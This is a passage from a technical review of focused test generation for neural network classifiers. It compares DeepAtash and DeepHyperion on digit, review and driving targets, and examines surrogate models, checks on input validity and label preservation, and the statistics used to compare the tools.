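NSGA-II with latent distance found the most failures close to the target in both tasks. For reviews, it also found the most on target, by a statistically significant margin. For digits, the GA with input distance found about as many on target (17.37 against 15.97, not a significant difference). Half of the GA's failures were on target, compared with 39% for NSGA-II with latent distance.

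The GA's result is surprising because the GA doesn't reward inputs for being close to failure. Once all 100 candidates are in the target cell, their distance to it is the same, so the GA has no basis for choosing between them. It keeps mutating them more or less at random, and the archive stores the failures. This was enough for digits, which suggests that reaching the cell was harder than making the network fail there.

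Results varied widely between targets. One version of the GA found the most failures on target for six of the nine digit targets. On the dark target for moves and orientation, NSGA-II with latent distance found 55.3 failures close to the target but only 1.2 on it, while the GA with latent distance found 66.1 close to the target and 10.2 on it. This fits the idea that NSGA-II keeps some candidates outside the target for variety, although the experiments didn't test this.

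NSGA-II with latent distance also produced the most varied failures close to the target. To measure variety, the researchers grouped similar failures from all six configurations into clusters and counted how many each configuration reached. For digits, NSGA-II with latent distance reached 49% of the clusters on average, while the others reached 31% to 40%.

Explanation distance gave poor results for digits. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps may leave out useful information or take too long to calculate. The GA results suggest that calculation time was the problem. The GA doesn't use sparseness to select candidates, so the distance measure affects little besides the archive and the running time, yet the GA's failures on target fell from 17.37 to 3.00 with explanation distance. The 2023 paper doesn't report the number of rounds in each run, which would show whether time was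 the cause.

For digits, a tester who needs failures strictly inside the target cell can start with the GA and input distance, which doesn't require a VAE. NSGA-II with latent distance is the better first choice for reviews, or when varied failures from neighbouring cells are also useful.

### When every test is expensive

DeepAtash can test a great many digits in an hour because the network classifies each one almost instantly. *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2024) applies the method to a much slower task, testing a network that steers a simulated car using camera images. Each input is a road, drawn as a smooth curve through control points, and a failure occurs when the car leaves its lane. The network predicts a steering angle instead of a class, but the search works in the same way. In place of the margin, the search uses half the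 lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre.

The program can calculate some features, such as the number of turns, from the road alone, but others, such as the car's average position in the lane, require a simulated drive. With a population of ten roads, the search without a surrogate completed between 105 and 133 rounds in ten hours. That is roughly 1,400 roads, at about 26 seconds each.

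A surrogate is a cheap model that predicts the result of an expensive test. The new tool, DeepAtash-LR, uses one as follows:

1. For the first part of the run, it simulates every road and records the results.
2. It trains the surrogate on those results.
3. From then on, it uses the surrogate's predictions to score new roads.
4. If a road appears to be on target or next to it, the tool simulates the road and uses the real result to decide whether to archive it.

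The surrogate consists of three linear regressions, each of which predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of numbers that describe the road:

prediction = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + … + *β*ₚ*x*ₚ

The models predict the car's average position in the lane, the variation in its steering and how close it comes to leaving the lane. For average position, the regression's mean error was 2.08, compared with 26.06 for a small neural network. The neural network did better on closeness to failure, with an error of 0.21 against 0.31. The researchers used regression for all three, partly because it trains faster, although no neural network took more than five seconds to train.

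An error of 0.31 is large in a search where every failure scores −0.1, so the surrogate probably can't reliably distinguish a failure from a near miss. The simulation in step 4 keeps false failures out of the archive, but it can't recover a road that the surrogate wrongly places far from the target, because the tool never simulates that road.

Zohdinasab and colleagues first compared the search with and without the surrogate on three targets. Sixty runs without the surrogate produced no failures in or next to a target cell, while NSGA-II with the surrogate averaged between 1.7 and 6.4 failures on target.

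The surrogate's speed may not explain the whole difference. It let the search complete only 1.4 to 2.7 times as many rounds, which seems a modest increase for such a large improvement. DeepAtash-LR also starts from the seeds nearest the target, while the original DeepAtash draws its first population at random. If the runs without a surrogate also started from random seeds, which isn't clear, part of the improvement may come from starting closer to the target.

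Across all eight driving targets, NSGA-II found an average of 3.82 on-target failures per run, compared with 2.46 for the GA. In the comparison between DeepAtash-LR and DeepHyperion-CS, the reported averages were 3.62 and 0.06, respectively. The 3.62 is slightly too low, since the reported results for the eight targets average 3.83, but the gap is large either way. On one empty target, DeepAtash-LR found two failures near the cell but none in it.

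Recent work suggests that several surrogates can sometimes work better than one. *DreamTest* (2026) used ten models together to test agents trained by trial and error. Each method proposed 50 tests, and a simulator checked how many exposed new failures. On a parking task, the ten models found 10.2 new failures, compared with 5.4 for the best single model. The difference was smaller on a simulated humanoid, at 12.7 compared with 10.8. No search algorithm was best on every task.

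*SimFusion* (2026) combined simulators of different accuracy to test driving systems and found about 1.6 times as many failures as a search with a surrogate. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) used a surrogate to choose drone test flights, and the share of critical tests rose from about 10% to 42%. Both papers counted failures of any kind, not failures in a chosen cell.

A surrogate saves little time with a small digit classifier, because the classifier already runs quickly. It could help when each image takes seconds to generate, as with a diffusion model. The tester could train the surrogate to predict an image's features and margin from its latent vector, then generate images only from the most promising vectors.

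### Recognising a stuck search

A search can run for its full hour without making progress. *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examines searches for good software settings and describes local optima as a root cause of such stagnation. To notice the problem early, the tester should record the lowest distance, the lowest margin on target, the share of invalid mutants and the number of failures in the archive in every round.

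| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest distance stops falling | Mutations are too small, or rounding hides their effect | Use unrounded distance, larger mutations or seeds nearer the target |
| Most mutants are invalid | Candidates have moved as far from their seeds as the rules allow | Replace more candidates per round, or use different seeds |
| Many inputs are next to the target but few are on it | NSGA-II keeps candidates outside the cell for variety | Switch to the GA |
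| Inputs on target keep high margins | The GA doesn't reward low margins, or the classifier works well there | Switch to NSGA-II |
| The archive is full but holds few failures | Correctly classified inputs occupy the places | Store failures separately |
| The failures look almost the same | They descend from a few seeds | Limit the number per seed, or cap negative margins |
| Roads that the surrogate places on target miss it in simulation | The surrogate has not learned from similar roads | Retrain it on the new simulations |

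In the published algorithm, DeepAtash-LR trains its surrogate only once and doesn't add later simulations to the training data. These simulations cover roads near the target, where accurate predictions matter most, so retraining on them could help and would take little extra computation.

The search could also run the GA until enough candidates were on target, then switch to NSGA-II to look for varied failures among them. The 2023 experiments ran each method only on its own, so the benefit of switching is unknown.

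If the distance stops falling, random mutation may be wasting effort on control points that hardly affect the target feature. The tester can find the useful ones with a test like the one Chen and colleagues use to rank the channels of their image generator. For slant, each control point's sensitivity would be:

sensitivity = change in orientation / distance moved

If moving a point by 0.5 changes the orientation by 0.02, its sensitivity is 0.04. The search could then choose the most sensitive points more often and move them in the direction that increases the lean.

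Trying other configurations is also worthwhile before concluding that a target is impossible. In the review experiments, one empty target combined a range of negative words with a range of verbs. Four of the six configurations found no failures on that target in 40 one-hour runs altogether. The GA with input distance averaged 1.8 failures per run, and NSGA-II with latent distance averaged 3.6.

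## Checking that generated inputs are valid and keep their labels

The search compares the classifier's prediction with the seed's label. If the seed was a "5" but everyone reads its mutant as a "6", a classifier that predicts "6" is right. Counting that image as a failure makes the classifier look worse than it is, and fine-tuning on it with the label "5" would train the network on a wrong label.

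Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one that a human expert can confidently label with one of the classes in the domain. A blot that nobody can read is invalid. Label preservation also requires that people give the input the same label as its seed. For a seed labelled "5", there are four possible outcomes:

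| What people see | Classifier's answer | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| A "5" | "6" | A failure |
| A "6" | "6" | A correct answer |
| A "6" | "8" | An error on a "6", which doesn't belong on the map for fives |
| No digit | Any | An invalid input |

Ordinary software often rejects invalid input with an error message, but a classifier returns a label for any image of the right size. The tester therefore can't tell from the output that an image is invalid.

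### DeepAtash's rules

For digits, DeepAtash accepts a mutant only if its Euclidean distance from its original seed is above 0 and below 2:

distance = √Σ(mutant pixel − seed pixel)²

Zohdinasab and colleagues don't give the scale of the pixel values, but it is probably 0 to 1, because a limit of 2 on a 0 to 255 scale would rule out almost any visible change. If so, the limit allows a change equivalent to turning four pixels from black to white. Shifting a sharp vertical stroke 20 pixels tall by one pixel changes 40 pixels, a distance of about 6.3, so a mutant can't lean much more than its seed. But changing four pixels may be enough to close the lower loop of a "5" and make it a "6".

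For reviews, the number of sentiment words must stay within five of the original. As the researchers describe it, this rule counts positive and negative words together, so replacing a positive word with a negative one doesn't change the total. Five extra negative words also matter far more in a review with six sentiment words than in one with sixty. The tool can also limit changes in the proportion of positive to negative words, but the researchers left this rule off in their experiments because they considered the limit on the count sufficient.

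To check these rules, they inspected some of DeepAtash's outputs by hand and found that all were valid and had kept their labels. They don't report how many they inspected, and the number matters. If a tester inspects *n* random outputs and finds nothing wrong, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad outputs is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives 14% for 20 outputs, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. Without the number of outputs, readers can't tell how much DeepAtash's failure counts might need correcting.

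### Whether small changes add up

Riccio and Tonella warn that some generators limit only the size of each change, so many small changes can add up to a large one. A hundred changes of 0.3 could move an image as far as 30 units from its seed. DeepAtash measures distance from the seed rather than from the previous mutant, so a mutant stays within 2 units of the seed however many changes led to it.

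Keeping mutants within 2 units of the seed limits drift but doesn't guarantee the label, because the true boundary between a "5" and a "6" may be closer than that. The search may also push mutants towards that boundary, because it favours digits with a low margin, and one way to lower the classifier's confidence in "5" is to make the digit look less like a "5".

Chen and colleagues saw signs of drift when they compared XMutant with DeepJanus. The share of DeepJanus digits that an automatic validator judged valid fell steeply after about 200 random mutations. Human ratings of validity and label preservation also declined. The seeds may explain part of the decline, since a digit that is still classified correctly after 200 mutations is one the classifier handles well and may need a large change to cause a failure.

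In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella found that failure-inducing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the classifier under test was good than when it was poor. A tester should therefore repeat the validity check for each new version of a classifier instead of reusing an old validity rate. The tester could also record how many mutations led to each failure, to see whether labels become less reliable as the search goes on.

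### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella had people judge the output of five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use generative networks, and DeepJanus moves control points. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images from fives in MNIST, 100 from fives in the SVHN house numbers and 20 from ImageNet's "pizza" class, except that DeepJanus had no usable input model for photographs.

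The researchers recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site, and two of them looked at each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten numerals or answered that the image showed no digit. The researchers dropped images if one person considered them valid and the other didn't. In this table, "kept" is the share of valid images that kept their label:

| Tool | MNIST valid | MNIST kept | SVHN valid | SVHN kept | ImageNet valid | ImageNet kept |
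|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

SINVAD's generated images of house numbers show why a tester needs to check both validity and labels. People accepted 90% of the images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a "5", so about 8% of the images (0.90 × 0.09) were real failures on fives.

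DeepJanus is the closest match to DeepAtash, and in one study 93% of its valid MNIST images kept their label. Weißl and colleagues' assessors saw the original digit in only 69% of DeepJanus's images, and Chen and colleagues also found a rate below 70%, though those two studies used different digits and settings. None of the three studies tested DeepJanus on a search for rare features, so even the lower rates may not apply to DeepAtash.

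Excluding images on which the raters disagreed also makes the results look better. On house numbers, the two raters agreed about validity for only 68 of DeepXplore's 100 images. They considered 52 of those valid, so at most about 41 of the 100 were confirmed failures. The 60% for SINVAD's photographs is six images out of ten, because the raters disagreed about another ten, which were excluded.

Some apparent label changes may also come from seed images that were already hard to read. DLFuzz makes only slight changes to pixels, yet half of its valid house numbers lost their label. SVHN images are small and blurry, and some include parts of neighbouring digits. Asking people to label the unmodified seeds as well would show how much of the loss the generator caused.

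### Validators trained on the original data

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so researchers have built automatic validators. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), Dola, Dwyer and Soffa treat an input as valid if it resembles the classifier's training data. They train a VAE on the same data and measure how well it reconstructs each new image. A VAE usually reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validator rejects images whose reconstruction score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold for digits, they use pictures of clothes as examples of invalid inputs.

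By this standard, an average of 42% of the tests from three existing generators were invalid. Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's score to the quantity that DeepXplore's search maximises:

new objective = old objective + *λ* × VAE score

The weight *λ* controls how strongly the search favors familiar images. Across four MNIST classifiers with 200 seeds each, the number of valid failures rose from 36 to 191, and across four SVHN classifiers it rose from 85 to 141. But the same VAE guided the search and determined which failures counted as valid, so the gain doesn't show that people would accept more of the images.

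The results often changed with the generative network used to check validity. For three of the MNIST classifiers, the VAE rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's images, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. The human assessors in Riccio and Tonella's study accepted every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed.

Riccio and Tonella compared human judgements with the results of two VAE-based validators, SelfOracle and Dola and colleagues' validator, which Riccio and Tonella call DAIV. SelfOracle needs no examples of invalid inputs. The tester sets its threshold by choosing what share of the training images it may wrongly reject. On average, the two validators' results matched the human judgements about 78% of the time.

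Despite that average, both validators were poor at detecting invalid images. On MNIST, people judged 19 images invalid and 459 valid. Both validators accepted all 19 invalid images, while DAIV rejected 138 of the valid ones and SelfOracle rejected 60. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, so their 87% agreement with people is just the share of images that people judged valid.

These validators also don't check labels, so an ordinary "6" made from a "5" passes because it resembles the training data. Maryam and colleagues gave this as a reason for relying on human assessors when they compared generators. SelfOracle accepted about 95% of XMutant's failing digits, but people recognised only about 70% as the intended digit.

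### When rare inputs look invalid

Dola and colleagues explain that a low density score means the classifier had too few training examples near that input. They treat this as a reason to exclude the input from the test, but a tester looking for failures among under-represented feature combinations has reason to include it.

A validator with a false-alarm target of 1% rejects the 1% of training images it reconstructs worst, which could include every example of a rare feature combination. For example, if 300 of 60,000 training images are thin, left-leaning digits, all 300 could be among the 600 images it rejects. Riccio and Tonella set SelfOracle to reject only 0.01%, or about six images in 60,000. This protects most groups that occur in the training data, but it gives no assurance about a cell with no training images.

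A validator's results can differ widely from human judgement. People accepted 61% of DeepJanus's house-number images as valid, while DAIV accepted none and SelfOracle accepted 1%. Redrawing the images had made them black and white, unlike the colour photographs in the training data. A tester might reasonably object to the loss of colour, but the validator would give a similarly poor score to a rare feature that the tester wanted.

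The conflict is sometimes less severe. On MNIST, SelfOracle accepted all 96 of the DeepJanus digits on which people agreed, and DAIV accepted 92. But DeepJanus did not target rare feature combinations, and the study didn't report how rejection rates varied across a feature map.

There is a good argument for Dola and colleagues' definition if the finished system has its own detector for unfamiliar inputs, which they suggest placing in front of the classifier. A post office, for example, could then send unfamiliar digits to a clerk, and the classifier's errors on those digits would do no harm. The tester would still need to know how many digits the detector rejects, because a change in handwriting could send the clerks more digits than they can handle. Without such a detector, the classifier has to handle every digit that people can read.

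According to *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022), outlier detection ignores much of the information in the data distribution. A tester can keep more of that information by using the VAE's score to decide which images people check first, rather than to reject images automatically.

Before using a validator in a target cell, the tester should run real images from that cell through it. If the validator rejects 30 out of 40 real digits that people can read, it is unsuitable for that cell. If the cell has no real images, the tester can use real digits from neighbouring cells, although this is weaker evidence.

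### Comparing each image with its seed

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, avoid relying only on the training distribution. Their tool, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, such as differences in pixels, texture and visual content. It works as follows:

1. People label some pairs of original and altered images as valid or invalid.
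2. A small classifier learns to predict those labels from the 13 measures.
3. HiL-TV accepts the predictions that the classifier makes with high confidence.
4. A person labels a few of the remaining pairs, and the classifier trains again.
5. The process repeats until every pair has a label.

HiL-TV was tested on photographs of power equipment in South Korea that a diffusion model had altered to show rain, fog or snow. A second test used altered pictures of cars and other objects from CIFAR-10 and counted a picture as valid if people gave it the same label as the original, so this test covers label preservation. With the same number of human labels, HiL-TV was 97% accurate on average and outperformed a VAE and another single-measure method.

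High accuracy still took a lot of human work, especially on CIFAR-10:

| Images | Overall accuracy | Share labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 96% | 19.5% |
| Power equipment | 99% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% |

The overall accuracy includes the pairs that people labelled, and the experiment assumed those labels were correct. At 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, all the errors were therefore among the 51.2% of pairs that the program labelled, so the program got about 8% of its pairs wrong.

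HiL-TV could suit a focused search because people can train it to accept a strong slant. It would need examples from the target cell, since several of its 13 measures flag any large difference from the original. One of the measures is a VAE's reconstruction error, so some bias toward familiar images remains.

### Whether typical images cost variety or failures

Instead of rejecting unusual images, a generator can make its images more typical to begin with. Merabishvili and colleagues tested this in 2026 with latent truncation, which moves a StyleGAN's latent vector *w* towards the average vector w̄:

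*w*′ = w̄ + *ψ*(*w* − w̄)

The vector is unchanged at *ψ* = 1 and keeps 60% of its distance from the average at *ψ* = 0.6. The researchers also tried an adaptive method that lowers *ψ* step by step for each seed until the image is acceptable.

They searched for misclassified images by blending each image with one from another class, as in Mimicry. For each setting, two people checked 25 of the results. Diversity is the average visual difference between the images they accepted, as measured by a neural network:

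| Images | Setting | Valid failures out of 25 | Seeds per valid failure | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | *ψ* = 1 | 11 | 46 | 0.194 |
| MNIST | *ψ* = 0.6 | 20 | 23 | 0.152 |
| MNIST | Adaptive | 15 | 11 | 0.252 |
| Clothes | *ψ* = 1 | 23 | 19 | 0.240 |
| Clothes | *ψ* = 0.6 | 24 | 16 | 0.166 |
| Clothes | Adaptive | 22 | 8 | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | *ψ* = 1 | 13 | 21 | 0.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | *ψ* = 0.6 | 17 | 9 | 0.383 |
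| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 13 | 20 | 0.421 |

Truncation at *ψ* = 0.6 made the images more typical, and the search needed fewer seeds per valid failure on all three datasets. People could not recognise one digit at *ψ* = 1 but could at 0.55, where the classifier misclassified it. However, diversity fell by 22% for MNIST digits, 31% for clothes and 10% for CIFAR-10. The adaptive method lost less diversity, and on MNIST it produced more diverse images than the search without truncation.

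With only 25 images per setting, some of these differences could be due to chance, such as 13 valid failures against 17 on CIFAR-10. The study also measured overall variety rather than the range of any particular feature, and that range matters more when the target is far from average. Suppose the average orientation is 0.1 and a digit has an orientation of −0.5. If orientation changed in proportion to the latent vector, setting *ψ* to 0.6 would move the digit to −0.26, outside a target cell that runs from −0.6 to −0.4.

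A tester could still use truncation in a focused search by lowering *ψ* just enough to make an image readable, then measuring its features again. StyleGAN can also truncate only selected layers, so the tester could leave the layers that control slant untruncated.

### A checking procedure

Human raters remain the best check on validity and labels. The tester should check each target cell separately, because the rates of valid inputs and preserved labels measured on ordinary digits may not hold for extreme ones.

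1. **Draw the sample.** If the cell has 100 failures or fewer, check them all. Otherwise, draw at least 100 at random. If about 70% keep their label, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and a sample of 200 gives about 6. Limit the number from any one seed, because closely related mutants add little information.
2. **Add controls.** Mix in some unmodified seeds and some generated inputs that the classifier got right. If raters recognise only 90% of the seeds, even a perfect generator would score about 90%.
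3. **Use at least three raters.** Three people can often produce a majority when two would disagree. Don't show them the seed's label or the classifier's answer.
4. **Ask an open question.** "Which digit is this, if any?" is better than "Is this a valid 5?", which suggests the answer. Merabishvili and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question of the second kind. For reviews, show the full text. Chen and colleagues' prompt for the language model described reviews without stopwords, a group of common words that often includes "not".
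5. **Keep the disagreements.** Ambiguous images are common near a class boundary, so report them as a separate group.

The tester should also report how often the raters agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of images and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is 0.67. In Ghobari and colleagues' study of power equipment, kappa was 0.69 after about three hours of training, and the researchers discarded about 13% of the images because the raters disagreed. With three raters, the tester can calculate kappa for each pair of raters.

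Suppose a search produces 400 apparent failures in a target cell for fives. Three people rate a random sample of 100:

| Majority answer | In the sample | Estimate for all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| A "5" | 70 | 280 |
| Another digit | 18 | 72 |
| Not a digit | 7 | 28 |
| No majority | 5 | 20 |

The corrected count is 280, with a 95% Wilson interval from 242 to 312. Counting the images without a majority as failures would raise the estimate to 300. The tester should also compare the classifier's answers with the raters' for the 18 relabelled images. If 15 match, the classifier was right about those. The other three are real errors, but on other digits, so they belong in a separate count.

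The correction also affects the cell's failure probability. If the search produced 90 correctly classified inputs in the same cell, the uncorrected value is 400/490, or 82%. If 85 of those 90 are still fives, the corrected value is 280/(280 + 85), or 77%, so the cell appears lighter on the feature map.

Checking generated inputs can reverse a comparison between generators. In Maryam and colleagues' MNIST experiment with the larger mutation step, the diffusion model caused a misclassification from all 87 of its usable seeds, and the GAN from 96 of its 99. The diffusion model therefore had the higher failure rate before the check, but after it the GAN had 42 real failures and the diffusion model had 12.

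## Measuring a focused search against a broad one

DeepHyperion finds failures across the feature map in a single run, whereas DeepAtash needs a separate run for each target cell. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared the two tools on nine digit targets and nine review targets to see whether the extra runs were worthwhile. DeepAtash found about twelve times as many failures inside the target cells, but the researchers had chosen those cells because DeepHyperion had produced few or no inputs there.

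### Counting failures and judging their variety

The comparison uses four measures, calculated for each run and averaged over ten runs:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Failures close to the target | Failing inputs in the target cell or in a cell that shares a side with it |
| Failures on target | Failing inputs in the target cell itself |
| Diversity close to the target | Share of the clusters of similar failures that the tool reached, among failures close to the target |
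| Diversity on target | The same share, among failures on target |

The researchers pooled the failures from all the tools under comparison and plotted them as points on a plane using t-SNE, which tries to place similar inputs near each other. They then grouped the points into clusters with the k-means algorithm. A tool with at least one failure in seven of ten clusters has a diversity of 0.7.

The main t-SNE setting is perplexity, which controls how many neighbours each point effectively has, as *J-PLUS* (2026), an astronomy paper, explains. If *p*ⱼ is the weight that t-SNE gives to neighbour *j*, and the weights add up to 1, then:

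perplexity = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

Perplexity is 5 when five neighbours are weighted equally and 1, its lowest possible value, when there is only one neighbour. Zohdinasab and colleagues set perplexity to 0.1 after looking at plots with different values. No set of weights can produce 0.1, so the program probably linked each failure only to its nearest neighbour, and such links give little information about larger groups.

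A t-SNE plot can mislead even with an ordinary setting. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proved that the plot does not always reveal how strongly the data are clustered. In one of its examples, the plot shows two clear clusters although the original points were almost equally far apart. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which t-SNE puts many dissimilar points in almost the same place. *J-PLUS* therefore checked its groups against known classifications and the original measurements. Zohdinasab and colleagues report no such check for their clusters.

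The number of clusters matters too. They chose it by silhouette analysis, which compares a point's average distance *a* to its own cluster with its average distance *b* to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The best number of clusters is the one with the highest average silhouette. If a tool finds three failures that look nothing alike, they can cover at most three clusters, for a maximum diversity score of 0.75 with four clusters but 0.15 with twenty. A tool that finds 40 failures could cover all twenty. A low diversity score can therefore mean only that the tool found few failures.

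The diversity score also depends on which other tools are in the comparison. In the test of six DeepAtash configurations, NSGA-II with latent distance reached 49% of the clusters close to the digit targets. In the comparison with DeepHyperion, the same configuration reached 85%, with the same average number of failures. Diversity scores from different experiments therefore can't be compared directly.

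### Separating a real difference from luck

An evolutionary search makes random choices, so one good run proves little. Zohdinasab and colleagues compared tools using the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one tool's results tend to rank above another's.

Suppose a focused search finds 4, 9, 12 and 15 failures in four runs, and a broad search finds 0, 2, 5 and 7. Ranked from lowest to highest, the focused runs come 3rd, 6th, 7th and 8th, which gives a rank sum of 24. There are 70 ways to divide eight ranks into two groups of four, and 8 of them are at least this lopsided in either direction. If the tools were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance with probability 8/70, or about 0.11, which is the *p*-value. Researchers usually call a difference significant only below 0.05, so these four runs of each search are not enough to show a significant difference.

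The Vargha-Delaney statistic, written *Â*, measures the size of the difference. It estimates the probability that a run of the first tool beats a run of the second, with ties counting as half. For a rank sum *R* from *m* runs of the first tool and *n* runs of the second:

*Â* = (*R*/*m* − (*m* + 1)/2) / *n* = (24/4 − 5/2) / 4 = 0.875

A value of 0.5 means that neither tool tends to do better.

Neither statistic compares averages. Suppose one tool finds 40 failures in one run and none in the other nine, while a second tool finds exactly one failure in every run. The first averages 4 failures per run and the second averages 1, yet the second finds more failures in 90% of the pairings. A tester who can run a tool only once may well prefer the second.

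*A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) recommends 1,000 runs per problem where possible. For one DeepAtash configuration on 18 targets, that would take 18,000 hours, or about two years on a single computer. Ten runs per tool are a reasonable compromise and are enough to detect a large, consistent difference. If every run of one tool beats every run of the other, the *p*-value is about 0.00001.

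Arcuri and Briand also ask researchers to publish every *p*-value, the effect sizes and the standard deviations. The DeepAtash tables give averages, mark which differences are significant, and report effect sizes only as labels such as "medium" and "large". Fiel Peres cautions in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* that such labels are only rules of thumb. Zohdinasab and colleagues have released their experimental data, so other researchers could calculate the missing figures.

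### What DeepAtash gained

For DeepAtash, the comparison used NSGA-II with latent distance. Zohdinasab identifies the other tool as DeepHyperion-CS, the improved version. Both started from the same seeds, mutated inputs in the same way and had an hour per run. The averages were:

| Measure | Digits, DeepAtash | Digits, DeepHyperion | Reviews, DeepAtash | Reviews, DeepHyperion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
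| Failures close to the target | 40.99 | 16.97 | 26.79 | 5.83 |
| Diversity close to the target | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Failures on target | 15.96 | 1.37 | 19.48 | 1.69 |
| Diversity on target | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

On target, DeepAtash found 11.7 times as many failures as the broad search for digits and 11.5 times as many for reviews. Close to the target, the ratios were only 2.4 and 4.6.

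The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, "up to 29×". It matches one row of the comparison table, a dark review target defined by positive words and verbs, where DeepAtash averaged 32.0 failures on target and DeepHyperion 1.1. The table also contains a higher ratio, 68, for the grey digit target defined by orientation and luminosity, where the averages were 6.8 and 0.1. But an average of 0.1 means DeepHyperion found only one failure in ten runs, and a second would have halved the ratio. Among the twelve dark and grey targets, the median ratio was about 7.5.

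The row that gives the 29× ratio also conflicts with another table. In the table of six configurations, DeepAtash averages 37.6 failures on the dark target for positive words and verbs and 32.0 on the grey one. In the comparison with DeepHyperion, these two values are swapped, and Zohdinasab's thesis repeats both tables. If only DeepAtash's values were swapped, the ratio for the dark target should be 34×. If the whole rows were swapped, 29× is correct but belongs to the grey target. The overall averages are the same in either case.

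Zohdinasab and colleagues write that DeepAtash outperformed DeepHyperion for every combination of target and features. Their own table shows exceptions:

- On the dark target for moves and orientation, DeepAtash found fewer failures on target (1.2 against 2.4), and they were less diverse (0.27 against 0.42).
- On the grey target for the same features, it found fewer failures close to the target (20.5 against 24.7).

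DeepAtash had the higher average in the other 69 of the 72 comparisons (four measures on 18 targets). The researchers report that about 80% of the differences were significant. If the tools were equally good, only about four of the 72 would be significant by chance.

The exceptions may be due more to the configuration than to focusing itself. On that dark target, the GA with latent distance averaged 10.2 failures, compared with 2.4 for DeepHyperion. The overall advantage doesn't depend on choosing the best configuration. The weakest configuration for digits averaged 2.68 failures on target, about twice DeepHyperion's average, and the weakest for reviews averaged 10.80, more than six times DeepHyperion's.

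### How often a run succeeded on empty cells

The averages for white targets seem to include many runs that found no failures on target. DeepHyperion found no failures on these targets, so every cluster on target must contain failures from DeepAtash, and DeepAtash's diversity should be 1. But the published values for the six white targets are 0.40, 0.20 and 1.00 for digits and 1.00, 0.30 and 0.30 for reviews. The most likely explanation is that the researchers clustered each run separately and gave a score of 0 to runs with no failures on target.

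If so, DeepAtash reached two of the white targets in all ten runs and the other four in only two to four runs each. On the white target for moves and luminosity, its average of 10.4 failures would come from four runs with about 26 each and six with none. A tester with a single hour would probably find no failures for four of the six targets. The difference between succeeding in three runs out of ten and in none, as DeepHyperion did, is not significant.

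### How the choice of targets favoured DeepAtash

Picking cells that DeepHyperion had rarely or never reached suits the researchers' purpose of imitating a tester who needs inputs that a broad search rarely supplies. But it also biases the experiment toward a low DeepHyperion score, particularly for white targets. The paper doesn't make clear whether they ran DeepHyperion again after choosing the targets. If they reused the runs that had produced the map, the zeros for white targets were certain in advance.

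Leaving out the white targets reduces the ratio on target to 8.4 for digits and 9.1 for reviews. The dark and grey targets still have the same problem, which shows up in the neighbouring cells. For digits, DeepHyperion averaged about 4.5 failures in each neighbour of a dark or grey target but 2.1 in the target itself. For reviews, however, the targets averaged more failures (2.5) than their neighbours (1.5).

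With orientation and luminosity as axes, DeepHyperion earlier found 7,292 failing digits per run, an average of nearly 12 per cell across the whole map. DeepAtash returned 15.6 on its dark target for the same two features. DeepHyperion's average is only a rough guide to a typical cell and can't replace a direct comparison, because it covers very unequal cells and comes from an older version of the tool. Still, DeepAtash's advantage could be much smaller in a cell chosen at random.

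A difference in how failures were counted may have worked against DeepAtash, whose archive limited how many it could return. DeepHyperion's finished map could supply at most five failures close to the target, one from the target cell and one from each of its four neighbours, yet its averages there go up to 37.6. The count must therefore include inputs that DeepHyperion had discarded, or come from a map with finer cells.

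### The cost of covering many cells

DeepAtash uses the whole hour to search for one target, while DeepHyperion divides the same hour among hundreds of cells. The comparison is therefore relevant to a tester who cares about a single cell. A tester with several targets on one map has to run DeepAtash once for each, but can cover them all with one DeepHyperion run.

Each pair of digit features had three targets. If one DeepHyperion run per pair had been used for all three, DeepHyperion would have found an average of 4.1 on-target failures per hour, compared with 15.96 for DeepAtash. This would reduce DeepAtash's advantage from twelvefold to about fourfold.

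DeepAtash's advantage over DeepHyperion disappears when there are about twelve targets on one map. In twelve hours, DeepAtash could spend an hour on each target and find about 16 failures in each. Twelve DeepHyperion runs, at 1.37 failures per target per run, would also find about 16 in each. This estimate assumes that the target cells resemble those in the experiment and that repeated runs keep finding new failures. It also averages over all three types of target. For white cells alone, DeepHyperion might find nothing, however many times it ran.

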